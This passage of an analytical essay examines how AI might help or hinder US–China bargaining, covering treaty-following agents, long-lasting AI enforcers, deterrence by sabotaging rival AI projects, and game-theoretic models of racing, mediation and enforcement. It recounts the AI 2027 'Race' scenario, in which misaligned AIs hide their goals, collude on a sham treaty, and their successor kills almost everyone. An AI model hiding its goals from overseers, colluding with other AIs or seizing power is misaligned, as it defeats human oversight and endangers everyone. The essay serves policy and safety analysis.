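### AI agents bound by a treaty

In a more modest design, each state keeps its own AI systems. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes agents that carry out a government's instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would check its plans against the treaty's text and refuse to do anything it judged to be a breach. If the treaty banned cyberattacks on power grids, for example, the agent would refuse a general's order to launch one.

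The proposal responds to the difficulty states have in making believable promises, which AI makes worse. According to *Law-Following AI 3*, an earlier essay, an AI that simply does what its owner wants will have reasons to break the law on the owner's behalf. States would then find it harder to convince others that they will keep their word once they have advanced AI. Maas and Olasunkanmi give the example of a country that leads in AI and promises to share the benefits later. They also worry that checking how a government uses its AI would expose its secrets, and that AI agents would find loopholes in whatever the government had signed.

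If the agents themselves kept the treaty, inspectors could check how a state had built them instead of watching everything it did with them. Inspectors would still need to check that the state had no other agents in reserve. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions the more basic assumption that an AI can really reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse.

Even a perfectly obedient agent has to interpret the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider having agents apply the general rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or writing special rules of interpretation into each treaty and setting up arbitrators or judges to apply them. The second option requires the states to agree on how to settle disputes, and AI was supposed to make that agreement unnecessary.

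Treaty-following agents would also do little about unforeseen events. In the earlier example of the Chinese laboratory that needs only a tenth of the computing power, an agent would correctly see no breach of the cap and carry on. Such agents could make existing promises more believable, but Washington and Beijing would still have to bargain over a new cap.

### Institutions that last for millions of years

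An AI enforcer might be very hard to remove. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people, could run an institution that pursues the same goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions. The paper mainly argues that this is possible, and treats whether it would be good as a separate question.

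They consider why past regimes have fallen: rulers died, soldiers and officials rebelled, or foreign powers intervened. An AI does not age, and exact copies can preserve its instructions. It could also do the work of the soldiers and officials who might rebel. If every great power had joined, none would be left to intervene.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how decision-makers might create such an institution. They would write a constitution, train an AGI to understand it and pursue its enforcement as a goal, and then give the AGI the power to enforce it. Copies of the original AGI, stored in several places, could later check whether the working versions had drifted from their instructions.

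The same durability would protect a bad settlement. *Freeing Thucydides* warns that the deal would serve whoever held power when it was struck, and could lock in bad goals. If the AIs were loyal to the great powers' leaders personally rather than to their countries, those leaders could take everything from everyone else and make the theft permanent. Under Fearon's theory this would be a success, because the only test is whether the parties to a bargain do better than they would by fighting.

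One reader of the essay was more hopeful, and thought that deliberate agreements would weaken the evolutionary pressures that reward the most ruthless competitors, so most people would get more of what they value. That seems plausible if most people have some say in the agreement, but much less so if two leaders make it between themselves.

### Plan A's handover

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed slowdown, would give AI a narrower role. As Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten, AIs would take over the "sovereignty layer" of government around 2040. They would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. People would keep the "policy layer", so the American president and the Chinese leader would still make everyday decisions.

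Alexander's reason is that the dangers left by then, such as nuclear war or a collapse of the agreement, would come from people, not from AI. The handover would wait until researchers were very sure that the AIs had the goals people intended. To give researchers that confidence, AIs as capable as the best human experts would spend years on safety research inside data centers they could not leave, while AIs from other companies and countries watched them. Ideally, this work would produce a new kind of AI whose good behavior researchers could prove mathematically.

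Alexander expects that each country would give its AIs its own values, or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and that the AIs would settle any conflicts through bargaining too complicated for people to follow. The two governments would then not have to agree on one set of values. This avoids part of the regress argument, because nobody has to write instructions for a single arbiter. But a country in a weaker position would presumably still get a worse deal.

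A veto over force also requires a rule about which uses of force are legitimate. Suppose China blockades Taiwan and the United States sends warships to break the blockade. China would say it was acting within its own territory, and the United States would say it was keeping international waters open. An AI that controlled both navies would have to stop one, both or neither, and each choice would favor one side. People might still decide ordinary policy, but the AI would in effect have ruled on the most dangerous dispute between the two countries. The veto is much easier to accept for an act that both governments already condemn, such as a nuclear launch by a rogue officer.

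### Consensus-1

"Race", one of two endings to the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario *AI 2027* (2025), describes a handover that goes wrong. The leading American company finds signs that its AI is working against it but carries on for fear of losing to China. By 2029 both countries have superintelligent AIs and huge robot armies, and they are close to war.

The two AIs then negotiate a peace. They propose to replace themselves with a successor, Consensus-1, which they would design together to enforce the treaty without favoring either country. Both countries replace their old chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, while each monitors the other, and crowds celebrate when the last of the old chips shut down.

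The treaty is a sham. Neither AI had the goals its makers intended, and the two have divided the future between themselves. Consensus-1 inherits a mixture of their goals. In 2030 it decides that people are in its way and kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The story exposes a gap in the argument of *Freeing Thucydides*, though it is not evidence that this would happen. Both of the essay's conditions hold in the story, since the AIs can construct a deal and people trust them. Each government could check that the other was installing the right chips, but neither could check Consensus-1's goals. The conditions are enough to get a deal signed, but the deal will be good for people only if the trust is also justified. Leaving the details to the AIs makes that harder to establish.

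The same project presents a handover as a disaster in one scenario and recommends it in the other, mainly because of what comes before it. In "Race", two governments on the edge of war accept an enforcer that untrustworthy AIs designed. Under Plan A, the governments would first spend about a decade checking each other's data centers and studying AIs that were not yet superintelligent.

### War before the deal is ready

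Another reader of *Freeing Thucydides* objected that rising stakes might lead to war before they led to a deal. A state unsure of winning the race might find the uncertainty intolerable, so that the situation "ends in fire". The reader asked why AI would improve coordination faster than it increased the risk of one side taking everything.

The essay does not really answer this. The author accepts that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but expects higher stakes to also increase the pressure to negotiate. If one state approached a decisive advantage, the others would bargain or make threats while they still could. The author also admits that deals and trust could take a long time to build, and that one state might win in the meantime.

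The more suddenly power shifts, the more dangerous the wait would be. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. If they started equal, the American economy would be about nine times the size of the Chinese economy after ten years. But in the first year its share of their combined output would rise only from 50 to 56 percent, and the two countries could adjust their bargain gradually. A breakthrough in AI that gave one side the same advantage within weeks would leave no time to adjust. A rival would also find it hard to judge the breakthrough, because satellites can show how many data centers a country has but not how good its unreleased models are.

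The handover itself could start a war. The two states could transfer weapons to the AI in small steps, and in the model Powell reworked, small concessions need not cause a war. But at some point the AI would become strong enough to defeat either state, and neither could back out after that. A state that suspected the AI secretly favored its rival would have to act before then.

Nuclear weapons give both powers some protection during the wait, since a state that falls behind can still retaliate as long as its missiles survive. The wait might also be shorter than it appears. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that superhuman intelligence may not be necessary, and "a billion saintly human-level AIs might suffice". But rivals that were still racing would have little time to find out whether their AIs were saintly. Verified limits on AI development could give them that time, but the two governments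 would have to agree on those limits without an AI to enforce them.

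## The case for deterrence or a lead instead of agreement

Some strategists do not expect rivals to agree on deep limits or to let an AI settle their disputes. They look for safety either in rivals threatening to sabotage each other's attempts to dominate through AI, or in one rival getting far ahead and then using its power with restraint. In theory, neither approach needs a treaty or a court.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

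Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks heads the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their approach mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds.

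Rivals would have reason to do this however the project turned out. If the leading state lost control of a superintelligence, everyone would be in danger. If it kept control, it might be able to disarm everyone else. Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, so they regard MAIM as a description of the present situation as well as a policy. The attacks could escalate in steps:

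1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage it, for example by corrupting the training so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks cut off a data center's power or cooling.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data center.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The threat works only if rivals can spot a dangerous project in time. They have to know where the large data centers are and roughly what is happening inside them. Above all, they have to know whether AI systems have begun to do AI research without people. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the most plausible path to dominance in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics in AI Frontiers. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* compares the scheme with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a moratorium whose members would bomb a rogue data center if necessary.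 Both schemes require a level of progress that outsiders can detect in time to stop the project before it is too late.

To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance how they would escalate. They also want data centers built far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people and be less likely to start a wider war. They want states to be able to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary uses of AI, through inspections if necessary.

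Nuclear deterrence works differently, because it threatens punishment after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two in a model. Let D be the damage from nuclear retaliation, I the cost of launching a first strike, and π the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons. Striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

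If D is 1,000, I is 10 and the strike has a one in ten chance of working, the prize must be worth more than 9,100. If the chance is one in a hundred, it must be worth more than 100,000. Reliable retaliation therefore makes waiting safe. In the same model's AI race, a winner that controls its AI dominates completely, so the loser cannot strike back. If the winner loses control, the loser is ruined too. Waiting is unsafe in both cases, so MAIM has to stop a project before it is finished.

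### Would the threat work?

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur, and gives a rough probability for each:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
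| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent. Delaney points out that the steps are not really independent, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

Each step is open to dispute. China might not expect to lose its power, since even a superintelligence could struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, and a few dozen surviving warheads might be enough to deter an attack. China might also prefer to catch up by stealing American models. The United States might keep developing AI in underground or scattered data centers. But a Chinese government worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for Washington to back down.

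People who prefer MAIM to an American race would keep data centers remote and would not give them the strongest possible cybersecurity, so that rivals could monitor them and sabotage them without bombs. People who prefer the race would harden the data centers and promise severe retaliation. Criminals and terrorists could also exploit weak security to steal the models.

### A lead used with restraint

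The other approach relies on one state getting well ahead. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to compete hard for a lead, so that it could use part of that lead to make AI safe and could oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that his plan seems to assume China would not go to war to stop the United States first.

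The danger is the same as in the earlier example of shifting power, where B attacked because it could not trust what A would do once A was stronger. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. They claim only that this strategy deserves comparison with the others, not that it is the best. They also stress that restraint would serve American interests, since a war with a near-equal would probably harm the United States more than the ability to trample would benefit it.

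Two things make such a promise hard to believe. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The country's leaders may also change, or change their minds once dominance is within reach. Patell and Guest examine four ways in which a state can back its word with a cost:

| When the leading state pays | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake | A dominant state may not need a good reputation, and its voters may not mind |
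| At once, whatever it does later | Spending money on a visible gesture | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base | An aggressive state would pay too |
| At once, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets that a third party holds | The assets may be worth too little compared with dominance |

Suppose dominance is worth 500 to an aggressive leader and nothing extra to a restrained one, and either would lose 100 in a preventive war. A restrained leader would pay up to 100 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 600, because peace would also give it the chance to gain 500. A rival therefore cannot tell from a simple payment which kind of leader it faces. A penalty for breaking a promise of restraint can change what an aggressive leader does, but in Patell and Guest's basic model it must be at least as large as the gain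 from dominance, here 500. If the leader would lose only 50 from a ruined reputation, it can make the promise, wait and then break it.

A stronger method would be to make trampling impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to check that nobody had a secret system without the safeguard, and that the approved systems would not help build successors that lack it.

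Patell and Guest suggest combining weaker measures for the near future. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI should behave, and appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could demand fuller reports on secret weapons that AI helped to design and insist on being consulted before a first strike. The wording of these requirements would matter. A war powers bill of 2014 covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, so it might not cover an AI-run attack, which could involve no service members and end sooner.

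Their more speculative ideas would require the United States to give up some control. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. It could also build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, or a switch that cuts the power to its own military data centers if it strikes first. The last two ideas need a machine to determine who attacked whom, and both sides would have reasons to deceive it. Each side would also want the machine to use tests that side secretly knew how to fool. A rule that stops a missile from entering a certain country is much easier to automate, because the missile only has to detect its own location.

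Patell and Guest think these measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was convinced the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to trample it. Less certain rivals would be easier to reassure. Suppose China's leaders see a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, an 80 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 90 percent chance that it would then trample China. The overall chance of being trampled is 36 percent. If China would lose 30 from war and 100 from being trampled, attacking is the better choice. If the measures cut the chance that the United States would use its advantage to trample China from 90 to 70 percent, the overall chance would fall to 28 percent, and China would do better to wait.

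Restraint can help while rivals are unsure of the advantage, but it helps less as the advantage becomes more obvious. It might still delay conflict if rivals expected to catch up later.

### Why a race could defeat itself

A congressional commission on China recommended in 2024 that the United States start a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument.

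A rival that understood the stakes might attack the leading state's superintelligence project before it was finished. The leading state could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would have no need to race them. It is unlikely to be able to keep such a large project secret. Its rivals might hold back because they thought they could win, but then the race would be close and would leave no time for safety. Spying would eliminate the lead if it succeeded and give the rival more reason to attack if it failed.

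The same assumptions make it more likely that people will lose control of the AI. A decisive advantage probably requires a very fast leap, because other states could keep up with gradual progress. That would leave little time to work out how to control the system, and losing control of a system that can defeat every army would be especially dangerous. Even if control held, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

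Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Here are their payoffs, with A's number first:

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these numbers, A should hold back if it is more than about 11 percent sure that B will too. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the low figure assumes that holding back alone is only slightly worse than both sides racing. If holding back alone were worth −80 instead of 0, A would have to be about 91 percent sure. The case for racing rests on the belief that being at a rival's mercy is terrible, so a worried government's threshold may be closer to the higher figure.

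In another of their examples, a government could race while fully aware of the danger. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. An agreement could persuade it to hold back by reducing the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 percent, even if some risk remained.

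### When pausing is in each state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out more exactly when a state would want to pause. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both get −C. Racing makes a state faster, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses and still wins doesn't face this risk.

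Let s be the chance that a racing winner keeps control, here 0.85, and let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. B stands for how much racing improves a state's chances, and equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures how uncertain the outcome is. If the rival pauses, a state prefers to pause too when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q / (1 − s) − 1.

If the rival races, a state still prefers to pause when

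C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)q / (1 − s) − 1.

Take two equal states, so that q is 0.5, and suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. A state that races against one that pauses then wins about 82 percent of the time. If C is 5, its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5), or about 0.08. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. The full table, with A's number first, is:

| C = 5 | B pauses | B races |
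|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.43, 0.08 |
| **A races** | 0.08, −0.43 | −0.33, −0.33 |

This is another stag hunt. Each state should pause if it is more than about 20 percent sure that the other will. Other values of C produce different games:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 1.59 | Both race |
| Between 1.59 and 8.86 | Both race, or both pause |
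| Above 8.86 | Both pause |

A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If W is 0.7, so that the loser keeps some of the benefits, a joint pause becomes stable once C reaches about 0.81. When one state has a lead, pausing is harder, because the state behind gains more by cutting corners. If the leader would win 73 percent of the time when both make the same choice, the state behind will join a pause only when C is at least 2.79. This weakens the hope that a country can race ahead first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards.

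Roussel and colleagues model a moratorium that is closer to a slowdown than a halt. When both states pause, one of them still wins, but more slowly and without risk. The result therefore supports a careful slowdown better than it supports a ban.

How governments compare extinction with defeat also matters a great deal. A government that thought them equally bad would have a C of 0 when the winner takes everything, so it would race. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

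Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to expect greater harm from losing control of AI. They cite expert warnings, polls, and the 2023 summit at which 28 countries signed a declaration about catastrophic risks from AI. But signing a declaration requires little of a government, and Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

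### Would a state go to war over AI?

Both approaches depend on how likely a preventive attack is. MAIM works only if the threat of attack is believable, while a leading state needs its rivals not to attack. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that any state would start a preventive war. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's program. The two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over something that looks as harmless as office software.

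They also see reasons for concern. States have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to become much stronger. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. The dispute over Taiwan and its chip factories adds to the danger, because a government might attack AI facilities as part of a war that began for other reasons.

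Fear that AI can overcome the countermeasures protecting nuclear weapons could be dangerous even if it were mistaken. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could do this, but a less confident government might fire early in a crisis. Both sides could also expect to win, because AI is harder to count than missiles and a state may not know that hackers have already crippled its defenses.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They describe the race as mainly an American story promoted by the technology industry, and warn that repeating it could push China into a real one. They also point out that a country can reduce the danger without an agreement by sharing what it learns about making AI safe. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want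 its rival to lose control of its weapons.

### Knowing where the lines are

A threat deters only if the other side knows roughly what would trigger it. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the rules of engagement are far less clear for AI than for nuclear weapons. Suppose an American company lets AI do 70 percent of its research, then 80 percent, then 95. China might object to the last figure, but no single step looks like a reason to attack. The United States could add computing power in the same gradual way.

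Delaney reports two replies. The first is that vague threats can also deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would. The second is that sabotage could show what a state will not tolerate, since the state would start with small cyberattacks and leave time to talk before doing anything worse.

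A weakness of the second reply is that secret sabotage, the least dangerous kind, also sends the least clear message. If hackers quietly ruin a training run, the company may blame a software fault and start again, but if they make the attack obvious, its government may feel it has to retaliate. Data centers also serve hospitals, banks and armed forces, so an attack meant to stop one AI project could look like the start of a war.

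Deterrence therefore needs a shared understanding of which projects would provoke sabotage and how a government could show that its own were not among them, though it does not need a court. Without that understanding, the state that feels threatened decides alone whether sabotage is justified and then carries it out. A hotline and a consultative commission, through which each side could ask about a suspicious data center or a failed training run, would reduce that danger while leaving the final decision to each government.

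Even then, the two governments would have to keep the standoff going for years. Delaney thinks this would depend on verification, because a state that could not check on its rival would be tempted to secretly try to build superintelligence first. A lasting version of MAIM would look much like a system of verified limits enforced by sabotage, though its supporters did not expect states to negotiate such limits.

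## What an outside arbiter can and cannot fix

People who want disputes settled first think the great powers lack an accepted way to decide who gets what, while people who want an AI to enforce agreements think the powers lack someone to make them keep their word. Which group is right depends on what is preventing a deal, because a remedy for one obstacle may do nothing about another.

| Obstacle to a deal | Remedy | Limit of the remedy |
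|---|---|---|
| Private information | A mediator who hears each side in confidence | Cannot make anyone keep a promise later |
| Commitment problem | An enforcer, or a slower shift in power | Needs agreed terms to enforce |
| A stake that is hard to divide | A side payment or a lottery | The loser may still fight |

In the earlier example of shifting power, B attacked although both states knew everything relevant and would have preferred a binding split to war. A mediator would have had no new information to give them. A judge could have ordered the split, but B would still have expected A to ignore the ruling once A was stronger. Only an enforcer, or a slower rise in A's power, would have helped.

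Side payments can sometimes work without an enforcer. In the earlier example of an island worth 100, A could keep the island and pay B 40. If A pays it all at once, B can take the money and attack anyway. If A pays in installments that stop when B attacks, B gets 40 from peace and 30 from war, while A gets 60 from peace and 50 from war. Both have reason to keep the deal as long as their relative strength stays the same. A lottery lacks this protection because the loser gives up nothing by fighting.

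### A model of secret arming

In game-theoretic models, mediation has a surprisingly large role when the obstacle is private information, even though it looks like the weakest of these remedies because either side can ignore a mediator. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, study how different kinds of peace talks affect a state's decision to arm.

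In the model, two states dispute a stake worth 1, which a war would shrink to v. Each state first decides secretly whether to spend k to become strong. States of equal strength are equally likely to win a war, while a strong state beats a weak one with probability p. Both states then make demands at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than the stake, the states settle and share anything left over; otherwise, they fight.

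The temptation to fight depends on the ratio

g = (pv − 1/2) / (1/2 − v/2).

The numerator of g is what a strong state gains by fighting a weak one instead of accepting half the stake, and the denominator is what it loses by fighting another strong one. If v is 0.7 and p is 0.9, a strong state expects 0.63 from fighting a weak rival and 0.35 from fighting a strong one. Compared with an even split, it gains 0.13 in the first case and loses 0.15 in the second, so g is about 0.87. It will accept an even split only if it thinks the chance that its rival is strong is at least g/(g + 1), or about 46 percent.

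Suppose arming costs 0.08. The states cannot both stay weak, because either could secretly spend 0.08 to gain 0.13. They cannot both always arm and then always split the stake evenly either, because each would secretly save the 0.08. In equilibrium, each arms with the probability that makes arming and staying weak equally attractive:

q = g − 2k/(1 − v).

Here each state has a one in three chance, q, of being strong. Two weak states split the stake evenly, a weak state gives a strong one 0.63 of it, and two strong states fight. The risk of war is therefore one in nine, or about 11 percent.

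### Why direct talks can backfire

If the two states meet before making their demands, each can tell the other whether it is strong, but neither can check the other's claim. Such talks help in a dispute that has already begun, because two strong states that learn they are evenly matched can sometimes settle. They cannot always settle, because if they did, every weak state would claim to be strong.

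Meirowitz and colleagues call direct talks "victims of their own success" because making war less likely between strong states encourages states to arm. Suppose talks prevent war between two strong states one time in five. Arming is then less dangerous, so the chance that each state arms rises from 33 to 42 percent. It stops there because a strong state again faces a one in three chance of war, which makes staying weak equally attractive. Each strong state runs the same risk as before, but there are more strong states, so the total risk of war rises from 11 to 14 percent.

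The result depends on what it costs to arm. The published proof covers cases where g is at least 1. In an earlier draft with the same title, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2017) also work out the cases where g is lower, as it is here. In this example, talks that make peace more likely at every level of arming have these effects:

| Cost of arming | Effect of direct talks |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.082 | They always increase arming and the total risk of war |
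| From 0.082 to 0.085 | They can increase both |
| From 0.085 to 0.13 | They can leave both states better off |
| Above 0.13 | Nobody arms, with or without talks |

Raising the cost of arming from 0.08 to 0.09 can therefore make harmful talks useful. No government could measure that cost so precisely, so the model works better as a warning than as a prediction. The model gives little reason to oppose hotlines, since the risk of an accidental war is probably not what keeps governments from arming.

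### What a mediator adds

Meirowitz and colleagues then introduce a mediator who has no army, no money and no information except what the two sides provide. The mediator meets each state alone, asks whether it is strong, and then proposes a settlement that either side can refuse. The design follows the economist Roger Myerson, who showed that a mediator can get the best achievable result using rules under which each side does best by answering honestly.

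With an arming cost of 0.08, the best rules for the mediator are:

- **Two weak states** always settle, usually evenly. The mediator occasionally proposes an uneven split so that a strong state posing as weak cannot tell from the offer whom it faces.
- **A strong and a weak state** get a split of 0.63 to 0.37 about 95 percent of the time and an even split the rest of the time.
- **Two strong states** get an even split about 10 percent of the time. Otherwise the mediator walks away and they fight.

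A strong state that receives an even offer does not know whether its rival is strong, but puts the chance at 46 percent, which is just high enough for it to accept. It therefore sometimes gives half the stake to a weak state when it could have kept more for itself. Because this reduces the benefit of being strong and leaves weak states better off, fewer states arm.

| | Chance that each state arms | Chance that two strong states fight | Total risk of war | Stake left after arming and war |
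|---|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 33% | 100% | 11.1% | 91% |
| Direct talks | 42% | 80% | 13.9% | 89% |
| Mediator | 32% | 90% | 9.1% | 92% |

Two strong states fight more often with the mediator than after the direct talks because fewer states are armed. A weak state that claims to be strong is then less likely to meet a strong one, so a greater risk of war is needed to deter it from lying. At the mediator's level of arming, direct talks could prevent war between only about one in 200 pairs of strong states, while the mediator prevents it between one in ten.

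The mediator tries only to end the dispute at hand, yet Meirowitz and colleagues prove that an institution designed to discourage arming could do no better with the same resources. The benefit of mediation is modest in this example but much larger when arming costs less. If arming costs 0.02 instead of 0.08, the same formulas give a 54 percent risk of war without talks and a 3 percent risk with a mediator.

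### Why enforcement can be unnecessary

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) compares such a mediator with an arbitrator who can impose a ruling. It takes the level of arming as given and finds that the two prevent the same number of wars.

In the example, the best arbitrator would order a weak state to give a strong one about 0.623. A strong state that knew its rival was weak would defy that ruling if it could, because it expects 0.63 from war. The mediator cannot impose 0.623, but it can reach the same average by offering 0.63 most of the time and 0.5 occasionally. The strong state accepts both offers, since 0.63 matches what it expects from war and an offer of 0.5 does not reveal that its rival is weak.

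Mediation helps only if the mediator can keep secrets and is prepared to walk away. Without the threat of a failed mediation, weak states would claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues argue that a mediator who cannot commit to leaving does no better than direct talks. An arbitrator who always imposed a peaceful settlement would do worse still, because in their model the states would never agree to take part.

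In the example, the result holds despite slight doubt about the mediator's threat to leave, as long as the chance that the mediator cannot leave, plus the chance that the two sides reach a deal without the mediator afterwards, is no more than about 10 percent. But a mediator between the United States and China would have to be willing to walk away when doing so would probably mean war between two nuclear powers. Few people would do that, and neither government would believe the threat. This seems a more serious weakness than the mediator's lack of an army.

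Whether a mediator helps also depends on what each side is hiding. In earlier work that both papers discuss, Fey and Ramsay found that a mediator of this kind has no advantage over direct talks when each side is hiding only what war would cost it. Keeping a state unsure of its rival's strength can make it accept less, because that strength affects what the state can expect from fighting. The rival's cost of war doesn't affect what the state can expect. A mediator could therefore help if Washington and Beijing misjudge each other's AI capabilities, but would help less if they misjudge how much the other cares about Taiwan.

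Finally, the dispute in these models ends when the two sides accept a settlement, and neither side later grows stronger and demands more. Enforcement is unnecessary only because the models leave out this commitment problem, so the result does not show that great powers could do without an enforcer.

### Why permanent deals are harder to agree on

Even with a perfect enforcer, the states would still have to agree on what it should enforce, and they would have more reason to fight over the terms. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models this problem in two stages. Two states first hold out for different versions of a deal until one gives way. They then carry out the deal, and each can gain by cheating until the other notices.

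Many political scientists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they care more about the future, because a state that cheats has more to lose. Fearon agrees that this makes a deal easier to enforce, but points out that it also makes states willing to hold out longer for better terms.

Suppose a deal produces benefits worth 1 a year, and the two versions give 0.7 to one state and 0.3 to the other. Without a deal, each state loses c = 0.5 a year. A state that cheats without being noticed gets a = 1.5 a year, and cooperation ends for good once the other notices. Let x be the larger share, y the smaller one, and r the rate at which a state discounts future benefits. The state with the smaller share will keep the deal if its rival would notice cheating within

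ln[(a + c)/(a − y)] / r years.

If neither state gives way at once, the average wait for an agreement is

(x − y) / (r[1 + 2c − (x − y)]) years.

| Yearly discount rate | Longest time cheating can stay hidden before the deal fails | Average wait for an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 5% | 10 years | 5 years |
| 1% | 51 years | 25 years |

The more patient the states are, the easier the deal is to keep and the longer it takes to reach.

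The length of the deal has a similar effect. A state that gives way today gets 0.3 a year. If it waits a year, it loses that 0.3 and a further 0.5 from waiting, or 0.8 in total. If its rival then gives way, it gets 0.4 more in each year of the deal. Without discounting, that adds up to 2 over a five-year deal, so waiting makes sense only if the rival is at least 40 percent likely to give way. Over a fifty-year deal it adds up to 20, and a 4 percent chance is enough.

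Fearon's model can produce long standoffs, but states in it often agree fairly quickly. The model also allows only two versions of the deal, and theory gives no clear answer about how long states will wait when they can propose any compromise. But when each state is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, it may hold out to show that it can manage without one. The United States and China could both do this if each thought it was winning the race in AI.

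He also thinks studies of negotiations may understate how much cheating matters. States that expect a deal to be unenforceable may never negotiate seriously, so researchers mostly see cases in which enforcement seemed possible. If better monitoring of AI chips made an agreement believable, states might argue harder over its terms.

### Permanent agreements about AI

An AI that could enforce a settlement for millions of years would be the extreme case. Neither side would need to worry much about cheating, but any mistake in the bargaining would last as long as the settlement. If the settlement divided the resources of space, a side might find it worth delaying agreement for years to get even 1 percent more.

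How much this matters depends on how heavily leaders discount the future. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the first fifty years account for more than 99 percent of a permanent deal's value, so a government would bargain about as hard over a fifty-year deal as over a permanent one. At 1 percent, those years account for only 39 percent of the value.

Fear of having no deal, by contrast, leads states to settle sooner. If each state lost 5 a year without a deal instead of 0.5, the average wait at a 1 percent discount rate would fall from 25 years to less than 4. Governments that expected an AI race to end in catastrophe would therefore have a strong reason to compromise. But both sides have to feel this pressure, because a government that is less afraid can wait for the other to give in.

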